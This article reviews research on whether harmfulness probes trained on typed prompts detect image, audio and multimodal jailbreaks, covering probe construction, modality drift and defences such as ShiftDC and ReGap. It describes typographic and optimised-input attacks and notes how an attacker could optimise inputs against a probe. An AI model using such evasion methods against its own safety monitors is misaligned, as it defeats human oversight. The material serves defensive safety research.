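# Do harmfulness probes trained on text catch image, audio and multimodal jailbreaks?

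## How text, images and speech reach the hidden states a probe reads

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score how dangerous a request is. The model already computes these activations to produce an answer, so a simple probe needs no second model and adds little more than one multiplication. Researchers usually train these probes on typed prompts because harmful text requests are easier to collect than harmful images or recordings. But vision-language models also accept images, and audio language models accept speech. People have used both kinds of input for jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

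A probe trained only on text prompts can fail on images and speech in several ways. With an image, for example, the model may not represent the harm at all, or may represent it in a form the probe cannot detect. The probe may also rank images correctly by harmfulness but apply a threshold that was set on text and is wrong for images. Studies often report on one of these failures and draw conclusions about another.

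### One request, three routes

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), a study of image jailbreaks, uses the example question "How can someone manufacture illegal drugs?"

When a user types a question, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen3.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video, has about 250,000 entries, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The model looks up one vector, called an embedding, for each token. The chat software also wraps the question in a template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins.

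These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at every position. Attention brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms what is there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write this as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t),$$

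where $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$. To get a sense of scale, Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, as *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists them. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 720 hidden states, and a probe typically uses one of them, or an average or maximum over several. The usual choice is the last prompt position. Attention only looks backwards, so the state there can draw on the whole input, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from it.

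If the user instead submits a picture of the same words in black letters on a white background, the tokeniser doesn't process the letters. A vision encoder, a separate network trained on images, divides the picture into patches and computes a feature vector for each. A projector then converts the features into vectors of the width that the language backbone (the text-trained language model inside the multimodal one) takes as input. In LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, the projector was a single matrix $W$. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives the projection as $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the image features and $H_v$ is the resulting visual tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the closely related Qwen2.5-VL,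 the patch vectors go into the context like any other token embedding.

Some newer models add more visual information after the input layer. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three backbone layers, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in the original DeepStack the later additions come from higher-resolution crops of the image, while Qwen3-VL keeps the same grid of patches and takes features from other depths of the encoder. The effect on probes is small, but a probe on the first layer of Qwen3-VL reads a hidden state to which the model has not yet added all the visual features.

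Speech takes a similar path but has its own preprocessing and encoder. Qwen3.5-Omni resamples a recording to 16 kHz and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, computed every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then compresses the spectrogram into vectors that each cover about 160 milliseconds. If the drug question takes three seconds to say, the backbone receives about 19 audio vectors. The stretch of sound a vector covers can start or end in the middle of a word.

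Audio designs differ more than image designs do. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model whose backbone receives two audio streams, one of continuous vectors and one of discrete audio tokens, each at 25 per second. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) examines five audio language models. One of them, DeSTA2.5, gives its backbone a speech recogniser's transcript alongside the audio features, so a text-trained probe that works on spoken input to this model may be detecting harm only in the transcript.

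Whether a request is typed, drawn or spoken, the last prompt position normally holds the final marker of the chat template, an ordinary text token that enters the first layer with the same embedding each time. Differences between these kinds of request can reach that position only through attention. This is a good argument for probing there, because a probe trained on text at least gets the kind of vector it was trained on.

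The vector may still land outside the region that text occupies. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the projector, on captioned images and text-recognition data, with the encoder and backbone frozen, and then trained all the parts together. This training rewards correct text about a picture, but it does not require the hidden states for a sentence shown in an image to match those for the same sentence typed. Researchers call the systematic distance between the two sets of hidden states the modality gap.

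### Building a probe

Training a probe on text starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of ordinary ones. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) uses 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list of 520, and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. He runs each prompt through the model and records the model's hidden states at every layer.

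Harmful and harmless training prompts can differ in ways unrelated to harm, and a probe may learn those differences instead. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and most Alpaca prompts do not, so a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly by punctuation alone. Llorente-Saguer strips the final punctuation for this reason. The same problem can arise with images and audio, where harmful and harmless examples can differ in font, layout, picture style or recording quality.

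Each prompt has to become a single vector. This can be the state at the last position, the average over all positions, or the largest value of each coordinate over all positions (max-pooling). The choice matters more for images than for text because an image can add hundreds of positions. Extra positions can raise a coordinate's maximum but never lower it, so a max-pooled vector may change a good deal just because an image is present.

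The simplest probe then uses the difference between the class means. Write $\mu_H$ for the average vector of the harmful prompts and $\mu_N$ for that of the harmless ones. The probe's direction, its score for a new prompt $p$ and its decision are

$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(p) = w \cdot h(p), \qquad \text{flag } p \text{ if } s(p) > \tau .$$

The score is a projection that measures how far the prompt's hidden state lies along the line from harmless to harmful. The threshold $\tau$ is a separate number that the first two formulas do not determine.

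The other common method fits a classifier to labelled examples. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, average the hidden states over the tokens of a text and, at each layer, choose weights $W_l$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \sigma(W_l x_{l,i})\big) + \lambda \lVert W_l \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x_{l,i}$ is the averaged vector of example $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities and $\mathcal{L}$ penalises confident mistakes. The last term pushes most weights towards zero, so the decision depends on a limited set of coordinates. The full detector, SIREN, collects these coordinates from every layer and feeds them to a small neural network. It therefore has no single direction, and geometric arguments about lines in activation space apply to it only loosely.

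Building a probe also requires choosing a layer. Llorente-Saguer fits a direction at every layer and keeps the one that performs best on a separate set of validation prompts. For a text-trained probe, the validation prompts are typed too, so this method can select a layer that works well for text but poorly for detecting the content of an image.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

For a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both or leaves them where they were. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one against the other, does away with the threshold altogether. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

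$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and chance gives 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as Foo and Lee note, offsets and scales in the raw scores don't affect it. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it can hide the failures of a filter with a fixed threshold. Suppose typed harmless requests score around 0, typed harmful ones score around 4, and the developer sets the filter to block scores above 2. If turning a request into an image adds 3 to every score, harmless images score around 3 and harmful ones around 7. AUROC is the same as for text, but the filter blocks nearly every image. If turning a request into an image instead subtracts 3, harmful images score around 1 and the filter lets them through.

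In this example, the shift of +3 would improve the AUROC if a study's harmful examples were all images and its harmless examples were all typed. The study would then partly measure whether the input was an image.

A logistic-regression probe has a default threshold at a score of zero, where its estimated probability of harm is one half. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses this default and notes that it was not validated on any data. A more careful method is to collect harmless inputs and set the threshold so that only a small share of them trigger the probe. Llorente-Saguer reports the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC, because two probes with almost the same AUROC can have very different true-positive rates at that setting.

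Even a 1% false-positive rate is not especially strict for a service whose users are mostly innocent. In a made-up example with 100 harmful requests among 100,000, a probe that catches 80% of the harmful ones at this rate would correctly flag 80 requests and wrongly flag 999. A modest rise in false positives on images would overwhelm such a service with false alarms.

### Harmfulness and refusal

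A probe built this way separates harmful training prompts from harmless ones, but the property it detects is less certain. A safety-trained model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could reflect the danger of the request or the refusal the model is about to write.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, were looking for refusal. They computed differences of means at the template positions that follow the user's instruction, which gave them one candidate vector per position and layer. They then selected the candidate that worked best as a lever: removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones. To remove a direction $\hat r$ of length one from an activation $x$,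 they subtract the component along it,

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x .$$

Later authors call this operation ablation and call adding a direction steering. Llorente-Saguer observes that the arithmetic is the same as for his harmfulness direction. The two procedures differ in where they read the hidden states and in how they choose a direction, one by detection performance and the other by the direction's effect on the model's replies.

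Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, hidden states grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing template markers, they grouped mainly by refusal. The researchers also appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. When they pushed the hidden states of harmless prompts along the harmfulness direction, the model tended to answer yes, but when they pushed along the refusal direction, it still tended to begin with "No". This is fairly good evidence that the two directions are distinct in the three text models they studied, but the finding is awkward to extend to images. If the dangerous words are in an image and a bland typed sentence follows, the last token of the instruction belongs to the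 typed sentence.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters most for jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak is a harmful request that the model does not refuse. A probe for harmfulness should give such a request a high score, but a probe for refusal can correctly give it a low one. Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, measures behaviour, so it can be high even when the model's hidden states represent the harm well.

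Many studies of "safety signals" in multimodal models measure refusal. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies "safety awareness" by placing inputs along a refusal axis. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, build their direction from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it accepted. Foo and Lee say that their direction is linked to refusal and may not be specific to harm, partly because their harmful and benign prompts also differ in phrasing. Findings about such directions are indirect evidence about harmfulness probes.

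### The inputs on which researchers test

A typographic attack draws the harmful request as text inside an image and adds a harmless typed instruction. In the standard example, FigStep, Gong and colleagues rewrite a question about making illegal drugs as the heading "Steps to manufacture illegal drugs", draw it above an empty numbered list, and type a request to fill in the items. Their question set, SafeBench, has 500 harmful questions on ten topics. FigStep changes the wording, the medium and the accompanying instruction at once, so comparing it with the original typed question does not isolate the effect of the medium.

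Other tests combine a harmful text with a related picture, usually from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 5,040 text-image pairs in 13 scenarios. The paper started from the observation that a picture of a bomb made a model more willing to answer a typed question about making one, but the benchmark moves the key phrase out of the typed question and into the image. The image shows a generated photograph of a bomb, the word "bomb" in drawn letters, or both, and the typed text asks for steps to make "this product". The typed text alone therefore gives a probe little evidence of harm. Some scenarios, such as legal opinion and health consultation, also contain questions that are not harmful in the AdvBench sense, so a probe that does not flag them has not necessarily failed to transfer.

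*VLSBench* (2024) describes about 2,200 image-text pairs in which the danger comes from the image, while the typed query is harmless and does not reveal what the image shows. Many of the images are not clearly harmful alone either, and the risk appears when the two are combined. This is harder for the model than reading letters in an image, because the hidden state has to reflect an inference about the combination.

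The basic audio test is AdvBench read aloud. Foo and Lee use text-to-speech to read 588 harmful prompts, 498 of them from AdvBench, in one fixed voice, and pair each with a benign prompt on the same subject. Because every clip is a word-for-word reading, the model could be internally turning the speech back into something like a transcript, in which case success would show that a text probe works on recognised text. Altered speech keeps the words but changes features such as speed, pitch, accent or background noise, which have no equivalent in typed prompts.

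To optimise an image or audio clip, the attacker makes many small changes to its pixel values or sound samples, usually guided by the model's own gradients, until the model complies. Gong and colleagues compare this method to adversarial examples in computer vision and contrast it with FigStep, which needs no access to the model's internals. An attacker who knows about the probe can also optimise the input to lower the probe's score, so good results on ordinary images give little assurance that the probe will catch optimised inputs.

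### Three meanings of transfer

When a paper reports that a safety signal transfers across modalities, it may mean any of three procedures.

In frozen transfer, the tester applies the text direction $w$ and the text threshold $\tau$ unchanged to hidden states from images or speech, then counts the hits and false alarms. If the hit rate stays high and the false alarm rate stays low, then the model represents the harm in the new modality, the text-trained probe can read it, and the text threshold still works, at least for the kind of input tested. Many studies apply the frozen direction but report only AUROC. A good AUROC on a fair test set supports the first two conclusions but doesn't show whether the text threshold still works.

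Re-centred transfer keeps the text direction but first subtracts an average offset $m$ that belongs to the new modality:

$$s_{c}(p) = w \cdot \big(h(p) - m\big) = w \cdot h(p) - w \cdot m .$$

D'Incà and colleagues estimate $m$ as the mean hidden state of randomly coloured images, which have visual structure but no meaning, so they need no harmful pictures. Their scores are then distances from a neutral image, and a text threshold must also be set relative to a neutral baseline. Alternatively, $m$ can be the modality drift, which is the average shift in hidden states when an image or recording replaces the typed version of the same request. The text threshold then applies unchanged.

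The second half of the formula, $w \cdot m$, is the same for every image, so re-centring moves all image scores by the same amount and cannot change their order. If a text direction ranks images no better than chance, subtracting an average will not improve the ranking. Re-centring can correct a threshold, and it can help when text and images share one test set. It can also alter results based on cosine similarity, such as D'Incà and colleagues' measure of separation, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the vector and the subtraction changes that length. A positive result from re-centring with a plain projection therefore shows that the text direction works in the new modality and that a common offset had made the threshold fail.

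Retraining a detector means fitting a new direction or classifier to examples from the new modality. If the retrained detector works, the hidden states contain something that separates harmful from harmless images or recordings. This may be very useful for building a filter, but it doesn't test whether a text probe transfers to images or audio, because the new direction could be unrelated to the text one.

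Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A frozen probe may miss harmful images because the model never represented the harm, because it represented the harm along a different direction, or because the scores shifted relative to the probe's threshold. A high AUROC on images alone points to a shift. Retraining a detector at the same layer and position helps distinguish the other two causes. If the retrained detector succeeds where the text direction ranks at chance, the model represents the harm along a direction the text-trained probe doesn't use.

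## Measurements of the gap between text and other inputs in hidden states

Whether a modality gap hurts a probe depends on how the hidden states move relative to the probe's direction, so a large gap is not always a problem. Suppose a text-trained probe gives typed harmful requests an average score of +3 and typed harmless requests an average of −3. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 0. The table shows the effects of different score changes when the same requests arrive as images.

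| Change from text to images | Mean score, harmful / harmless | AUROC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 / −3 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Every score rises by 4 | +7 / +1 | 1.00 | 100% | 84% |
| Every score falls by 4 | −1 / −7 | 1.00 | 16% | 0% |
| The two means move closer together | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.76 | 69% | 31% |
| Shift at right angles to the probe | +3 / −3 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

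Re-centred transfer can correct a uniform shift, but not compression, where the means for harmful and harmless inputs move closer together and the probe ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones less reliably. Under compression, if the developer raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless images trigger the probe, the probe detects about 9% of harmful images.

A shift $d$ at right angles to the probe's direction $w$ doesn't change the probe's score, however large the shift is, because $w \cdot (h + d) = w \cdot h$ when $w \cdot d = 0$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random shift typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so the distance between text and image states is a poor predictor of how a probe will behave. This only holds at the layer where the shift occurs. Attention and MLP updates in later layers depend on the shifted state, so they can change the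 score of a probe applied there.

A uniform shift and compression can both lower the mean for harmful inputs. Telling them apart requires measuring harmless inputs too, to see whether their mean moved by the same amount. Several of the studies below measured only harmful inputs.

### Blank images

Early work on the gap tried to explain why vision-language models answered typed harmful requests that their language backbones refused. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, ShareGPT4V. One of their datasets, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 malicious typed queries with harmless pictures that aren't needed to answer them. They presented each query alone, with its picture, with a blank image, with a noisy version of the picture, and with a written caption instead of the picture.

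The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the queries with their original pictures, 56.9% with a blank image and 57.2% with noise. With text only, the rate was 1.9%, or 5.5% if the text included a caption. The content of the picture therefore had little effect on the rate of unsafe answers. Adding a picture had a weaker effect on a second dataset of typed jailbreak prompts, where it raised the rate from 12.7% to 21.5%.

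Liu and colleagues then plotted the last token's hidden state at the top layer using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. The text-only inputs and the inputs with images formed separate clusters, even when the image was blank. This is good evidence that adding an image shifts the hidden state, but the plots can't show whether a probe would still work after the shift. All the queries sought harmful answers, so there was no harmless group to compare, and the direction of greatest variation could be at right angles to a harmfulness direction.

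The correction method CMRM estimates how adding a meaningless image shifts the hidden state of a text query, then subtracts that shift from the hidden states of inputs with real images. The unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.2% with a separate estimate for each query, and to 5.4% with a single estimate for the whole dataset. Accuracy on the science questions in ScienceQA fell by about two points in both cases. The shift therefore seems to affect refusal, though this experiment didn't test a harm classifier.

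*VLM-GUARD* (2025) added the missing harmless group. In its plots of LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmful and harmless "How to" questions were largely distinct without an image but overlapped when paired with a blank one. This looks like compression, though the groups may still be separate in dimensions that the two-dimensional plots don't show. The model answered 15% of 100 harmful instructions without an image and 34% with the blank image.

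The defence in *VLM-GUARD* contains something close to a frozen probe. It takes a direction from typed harmful and harmless questions, projects each new hidden state onto it, and steers the model towards refusal if the result is above zero. Attack success with the blank image fell from 34% to 6%. The safety results reflect both the threshold check and the steering, so they do not measure how often the check detected a harmful request.

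Later behavioural studies suggest that the blank-image effect is much less general than it looked in 2024. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) added an identical white canvas to typed requests across several models. The attack success rate rose from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and by 39 percentage points on another open-weight model. Three models hosted by their developers became stricter, while a fourth hosted model and two other open-weight models did not change. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found similar variation among ten models. Five refused more than 90% of directly harmful typed queries whatever image came with them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful image, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image than with none. A developer who measures the effect of an image on one model therefore can't assume that the effect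 on another will be in the same direction.

### A text-trained classifier on image inputs

The most direct measurement for probes is in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which studied two early vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The researchers collected safe and unsafe requests with related images, and made a text-only version of each by replacing the image with a caption written by a vision-language model. They then trained a linear classifier at every layer on the last token's hidden state.

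Frozen transfer, which here means applying text-trained classifiers to images without retraining, failed on these two models. In the middle layers, classifiers trained and tested on the text versions of the inputs were about 90% accurate, but the same classifiers were only about 60% accurate on the image versions. They correctly labelled about 95% of safe image inputs but only about 30% of unsafe ones.

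The error rates also suggest how the probe failed on images. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the safe and unsafe means are about 1.1 standard deviations apart for images, compared with about 2.6 for text. The midpoint between the image means is also about 1.1 standard deviations on the safe side of the threshold. The image scores would then be both shifted and compressed, and even the best threshold would reach only about 71% accuracy. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but another result from the same experiment supports them. When Zou and colleagues trained new classifiers on the image inputs, accuracy was only about 65%. Changing the direction therefore didn't help much either, which suggests that little information about harm was available to a linear classifier at the last position in these models.

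The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the medium. A caption puts the important parts of a picture into words, and the captioning model had access to the request when it wrote the caption. The text version could therefore state a danger that the model being tested would have to infer from the image.

Zou and colleagues emphasised the shift. They defined a safety direction $s$ as the mean hidden state of safe text minus that of unsafe text, and compared it with the average displacement from text to images using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that succeeded as jailbreaks and below 0.2 for those that failed. Adding blank images also gave a positive value. A similarity of 0.7 is large in a space with thousands of dimensions, so for successful jailbreaks the displacement points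 largely towards the safe side. But all of these comparisons used only harmful requests. Compression would also move the harmful mean towards the safe side, so the similarities alone don't establish a uniform shift.

Their correction, ShiftDC, works on one input at a time. It runs the model on the image version and on the captioned text version, which gives hidden states $x_{\text{img}}$ and $x_{\text{cap}}$. It then removes the part of their difference that lies along the safety direction:

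$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{img}} - \frac{(x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^{2}}\, s .$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives

$$\hat{x} \cdot s = x_{\text{img}} \cdot s - (x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}}) \cdot s = x_{\text{cap}} \cdot s .$$

After ShiftDC's correction, an image input has exactly the same safety score as its caption. Re-centring, including D'Incà and colleagues' version with neutral images, applies one correction to every input, whereas ShiftDC's correction depends on the caption. Zou and colleagues found that the hidden states of safe and unsafe image inputs separated again after ShiftDC's correction. Along the safety direction, this follows from the formula, because the scores come from the captions. ShiftDC may be a good defence, but its success doesn't show that a direction derived from text can detect harm in an image.

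As a defence, it cut FigStep's attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 8.5%. On the MM-SafetyBench images that combine a generated picture with drawn words, the rate fell from 70.5% to 43.6%, slightly below the 49.2% for the text version of the benchmark. Scores on two general vision benchmarks hardly changed. The defence needs an extra pass to write the caption and another to read the caption's hidden states.

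### Gap size across models

If the modality gap causes unsafe answers, models with larger gaps should be less safe. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested this using a measure called the modality integration rate (MIR). It compares the cloud of image-token vectors with the cloud of text-token vectors at each of the $K$ layers:

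$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{FID}\big(\text{image vectors at layer } k,\ \text{text vectors at layer } k\big).$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) grows when two clouds of vectors differ in centre or shape. Before computing FID, the method rescales the vectors so that the average text vector has length one, and it removes outliers.

The researchers compared MIR with the share of unsafe answers on HADES, a set of 750 harmful text prompts, here paired with related pictures from the web. The correlation was 0.71 for MIR measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 after pretraining, the earlier stage, which trains only the projector. The two MIR measurements correlated at 0.93 with each other, so the gap seems to arise early and persist.

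These correlations were calculated from very few models. The paper's table of MIR values lists four versions of LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and the researchers' own modified model. The ordinary and LoRA versions of each LLaVA size, which differ only in how fine-tuning updates the weights, have the same pretraining value. With five data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with six, about 0.81. The relationship could also reflect other differences between the models, such as size or training data quality.

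An experiment on the training process gives stronger evidence. The method, REGAP (pretraining), adds a penalty for the distance between the $m$ image vectors $f^{v}$ and the $n$ text vectors $f^{t}$ of each captioned picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert f_a^{v} - f_b^{t} \rVert_2^2 .$$

On its own, this penalty would be smallest if every image vector equalled the average of the caption's text vectors, but the vectors would then lose the image's visual information. The ordinary captioning objective counters this by rewarding vectors that still let the backbone describe the image.

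On LLaVA-1.5-7B-LoRA, the average unsafe rate over seven test sets fell from 50.4% to 44.8%, still far above the text-only backbone's 12.4%. The rate fell most on the HADES prompts with web pictures, from 68.3% to 52.0%. It barely changed on FigStep, from 59.0% to 58.8%, and stayed at 36.4% on the MM-SafetyBench images that combine pictures and drawn words.

HADES prompts are harmful typed text, so these results show that bringing image vectors closer to text helped LLaVA refuse dangerous words typed next to an image, but barely helped when the words were inside the image, as in FigStep. After fine-tuning, the modified model had an MIR of 1.85, the lowest in the comparison, against 3.81 for the original, so a smaller gap was not enough to fix FigStep on this model. ShareGPT4V improved more on FigStep, from 46.9% to 35.1%, so the result depends on the model.

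Yang and colleagues did not fit a harmfulness probe. MIR compares image tokens with text tokens, whereas most probes use the hidden state at the last prompt position. A model could have a large MIR and still encode an image's meaning at that position in a form that a text-trained probe can detect.

### Refusal under modality drift

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the gap so far in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They studied three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. They claim that modality drift weakens the separation between requests a model refuses and requests it answers, even when the drift is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

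Each model first received AdvBench's 520 harmful typed instructions, which it either refused or answered. At each layer $l$, the refusal direction $r^l$ is the mean final-token state of the refused instructions minus that of the answered ones. Safety-trained models refuse nearly all such instructions, so the mean for answered instructions may rest on few examples.

For the drift they used Omni-SafetyBench, which presents 972 harmful requests in 24 combinations of text, image, audio and video. They set aside 472 requests, formed $N$ pairs of a typed version $t_i$ and a multimodal version $v_i$, and computed the average displacement $d^l$. They then removed the part along the refusal direction:

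$$d^{l} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( h^{l}(v_i) - h^{l}(t_i) \big), \qquad g^{l} = d^{l} - \frac{d^{l} \cdot r^{l}}{\lVert r^{l} \rVert^{2}}\, r^{l} .$$

The remaining vector $g^l$ is their drift direction. Removing the refusal component lets them study how movement orthogonal to the refusal direction affects refusal, but it also discards the part of the drift that Zou and colleagues had focused on. A uniform shift along the refusal direction would make a fixed threshold unreliable, but $g^l$ doesn't capture any such shift.

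Each input has a refusal coordinate, $h^l \cdot r^l$, and a drift coordinate, $h^l \cdot g^l$. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, adding audio moved inputs away from the text region, and image-only inputs were furthest from it. Refused and answered requests still lay roughly along the refusal axis derived from text, but they overlapped more as drift increased.

Guo and colleagues quantified this overlap with conditional refusal separability (CRS). They slide a window along the drift coordinate and, within each window, compare the refusal coordinates of harmful requests that the model refused with those of harmful requests that it answered. The measure is the silhouette coefficient. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ the average distance to the other group. Its value is

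$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and CRS is the average over all points in the window. The result lies between −1 and 1, with higher values for better separation.

If the two groups had means of +3 and −3 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the worked example, CRS would be about 0.8. Shrinking the means to +0.5 and −0.5 would reduce it to about 0.14, but adding 4 to every score would not change it. CRS can therefore show compression along the refusal direction but not a uniform shift.

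In all three models, CRS fell and attack success rose as the drift coordinate increased, a pattern the researchers call safety geometry collapse. This doesn't establish that drift caused the changes, because inputs of the same format cluster in a narrow range of drift. Inputs with different drift therefore mostly differ in format too, such as speech with text versus an image alone, and the model can read some formats better than others.

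The same paper estimated a separate refusal direction for each format and found that these directions were very similar, especially at the final layer. This supports using a shared refusal axis, although one would most expect agreement at the final layer, because the model is about to produce its first output token there and refusals tend to begin with similar words whether the request was typed or spoken. Foo and Lee's comparison of text and speech directions is relevant to the same question for audio.

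### Subtracting the drift

To test whether drift causes unsafe answers, Guo and colleagues subtracted it from the hidden states at every layer while the model read the input:

$$h^{l\prime}(x) = h^{l}(x) - \lambda\, g^{l} .$$

Larger values of $\lambda$ generally lowered attack success. In Qwen3-Omni, refused and answered requests also became easier to separate along the refusal direction. Small corrections sometimes improved performance on ordinary multimodal tasks, but large ones reduced it, presumably because they removed useful information about the image or sound.

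Subtracting $g^l$ cannot change the refusal coordinate at layer $l$, because the two directions are at right angles there. To see what happened afterwards, the researchers applied a small correction to earlier layers and measured how far the refusal coordinate moved at a later one:

$$S^{l}(x) = \frac{\tilde{h}^{l}(x) \cdot r^{l} - h_0^{l}(x) \cdot r^{l}}{\lVert r^{l} \rVert} .$$

Here $h_0^l$ is the original hidden state and $\tilde h^l$ is the state after the earlier correction. Harmful inputs scored much higher than benign ones, and harmful requests the model had originally answered scored higher than those it had refused. The researchers call this self-rectification and interpret it as the model recovering its ability to recognise harm once part of the drift is removed.

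Some of this movement has a simpler explanation. Each layer adds its updates to the previous hidden state, so the subtracted vector passes directly to the next layer, where the refusal direction may be slightly different. A vector at right angles to $r^l$ need not be at right angles to $r^{l+1}$, so the subtraction can change the refusal coordinate even if the model doesn't detect the harm again. But this direct effect is the same for every input. It can't explain why the coordinate moves more for harmful inputs than for benign ones, so that difference must come from the attention and MLP updates. The difference is therefore better evidence for self-rectification than the size of the movement alone.

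The resulting defence, ReGap (inference), uses the score $S(x)$ to choose how much drift to remove. It runs the model once without correction and once with a small correction of 0.1, stopping both passes at a diagnostic layer. If $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold, it applies the stronger of two correction settings to the full input; otherwise, it applies the weaker one. The model then generates its answer without further intervention.

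The table compares this defence with ShiftDC. The first three result columns give attack success rates (lower is better). Omni-SafetyBench figures are averages over its formats, and AudioJailBench contains spoken jailbreaks. MMAU measures accuracy on ordinary audio understanding (higher is better).

| Model | Defence | Omni-SafetyBench | AudioJailBench | MM-SafetyBench | MMAU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
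| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | None | 65.7% | 49.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| | ShiftDC | 33.1% | 22.2% | 46.3% | 3.2% |
| | ReGap (inference) | 20.8% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 66.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | None | 64.1% | 45.6% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| | ShiftDC | 47.1% | 6.6% | 57.6% | 29.2% |
| | ReGap (inference) | 27.8% | 9.2% | 65.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | None | 54.5% | 26.4% | 58.1% | 77.6% |
| | ShiftDC | 29.2% | 18.2% | 26.9% | 71.2% |
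| | ReGap (inference) | 27.5% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 76.8% |

On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ReGap (inference) reduced average attack success from 65.7% to 20.8% with no loss on the audio benchmark. On image inputs alone, it reduced attack success from 82.1% to 17.1%. Its advantage over ShiftDC was less consistent on the other two models, where ShiftDC did better on MM-SafetyBench. On that benchmark, ReGap (inference) barely improved on the undefended MiniCPM-o-4.5. ShiftDC's main weakness in this comparison was that it worsened performance on ordinary audio tasks for two of the three models.

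The ShiftDC in this table also differs from the original, because Guo and colleagues rebuilt it with their own refusal direction instead of the direction between safe and unsafe requests that Zou and colleagues used. The Omni-SafetyBench rates count only responses that showed the model had understood the request, so the rates before and after a defence may cover different sets of requests.

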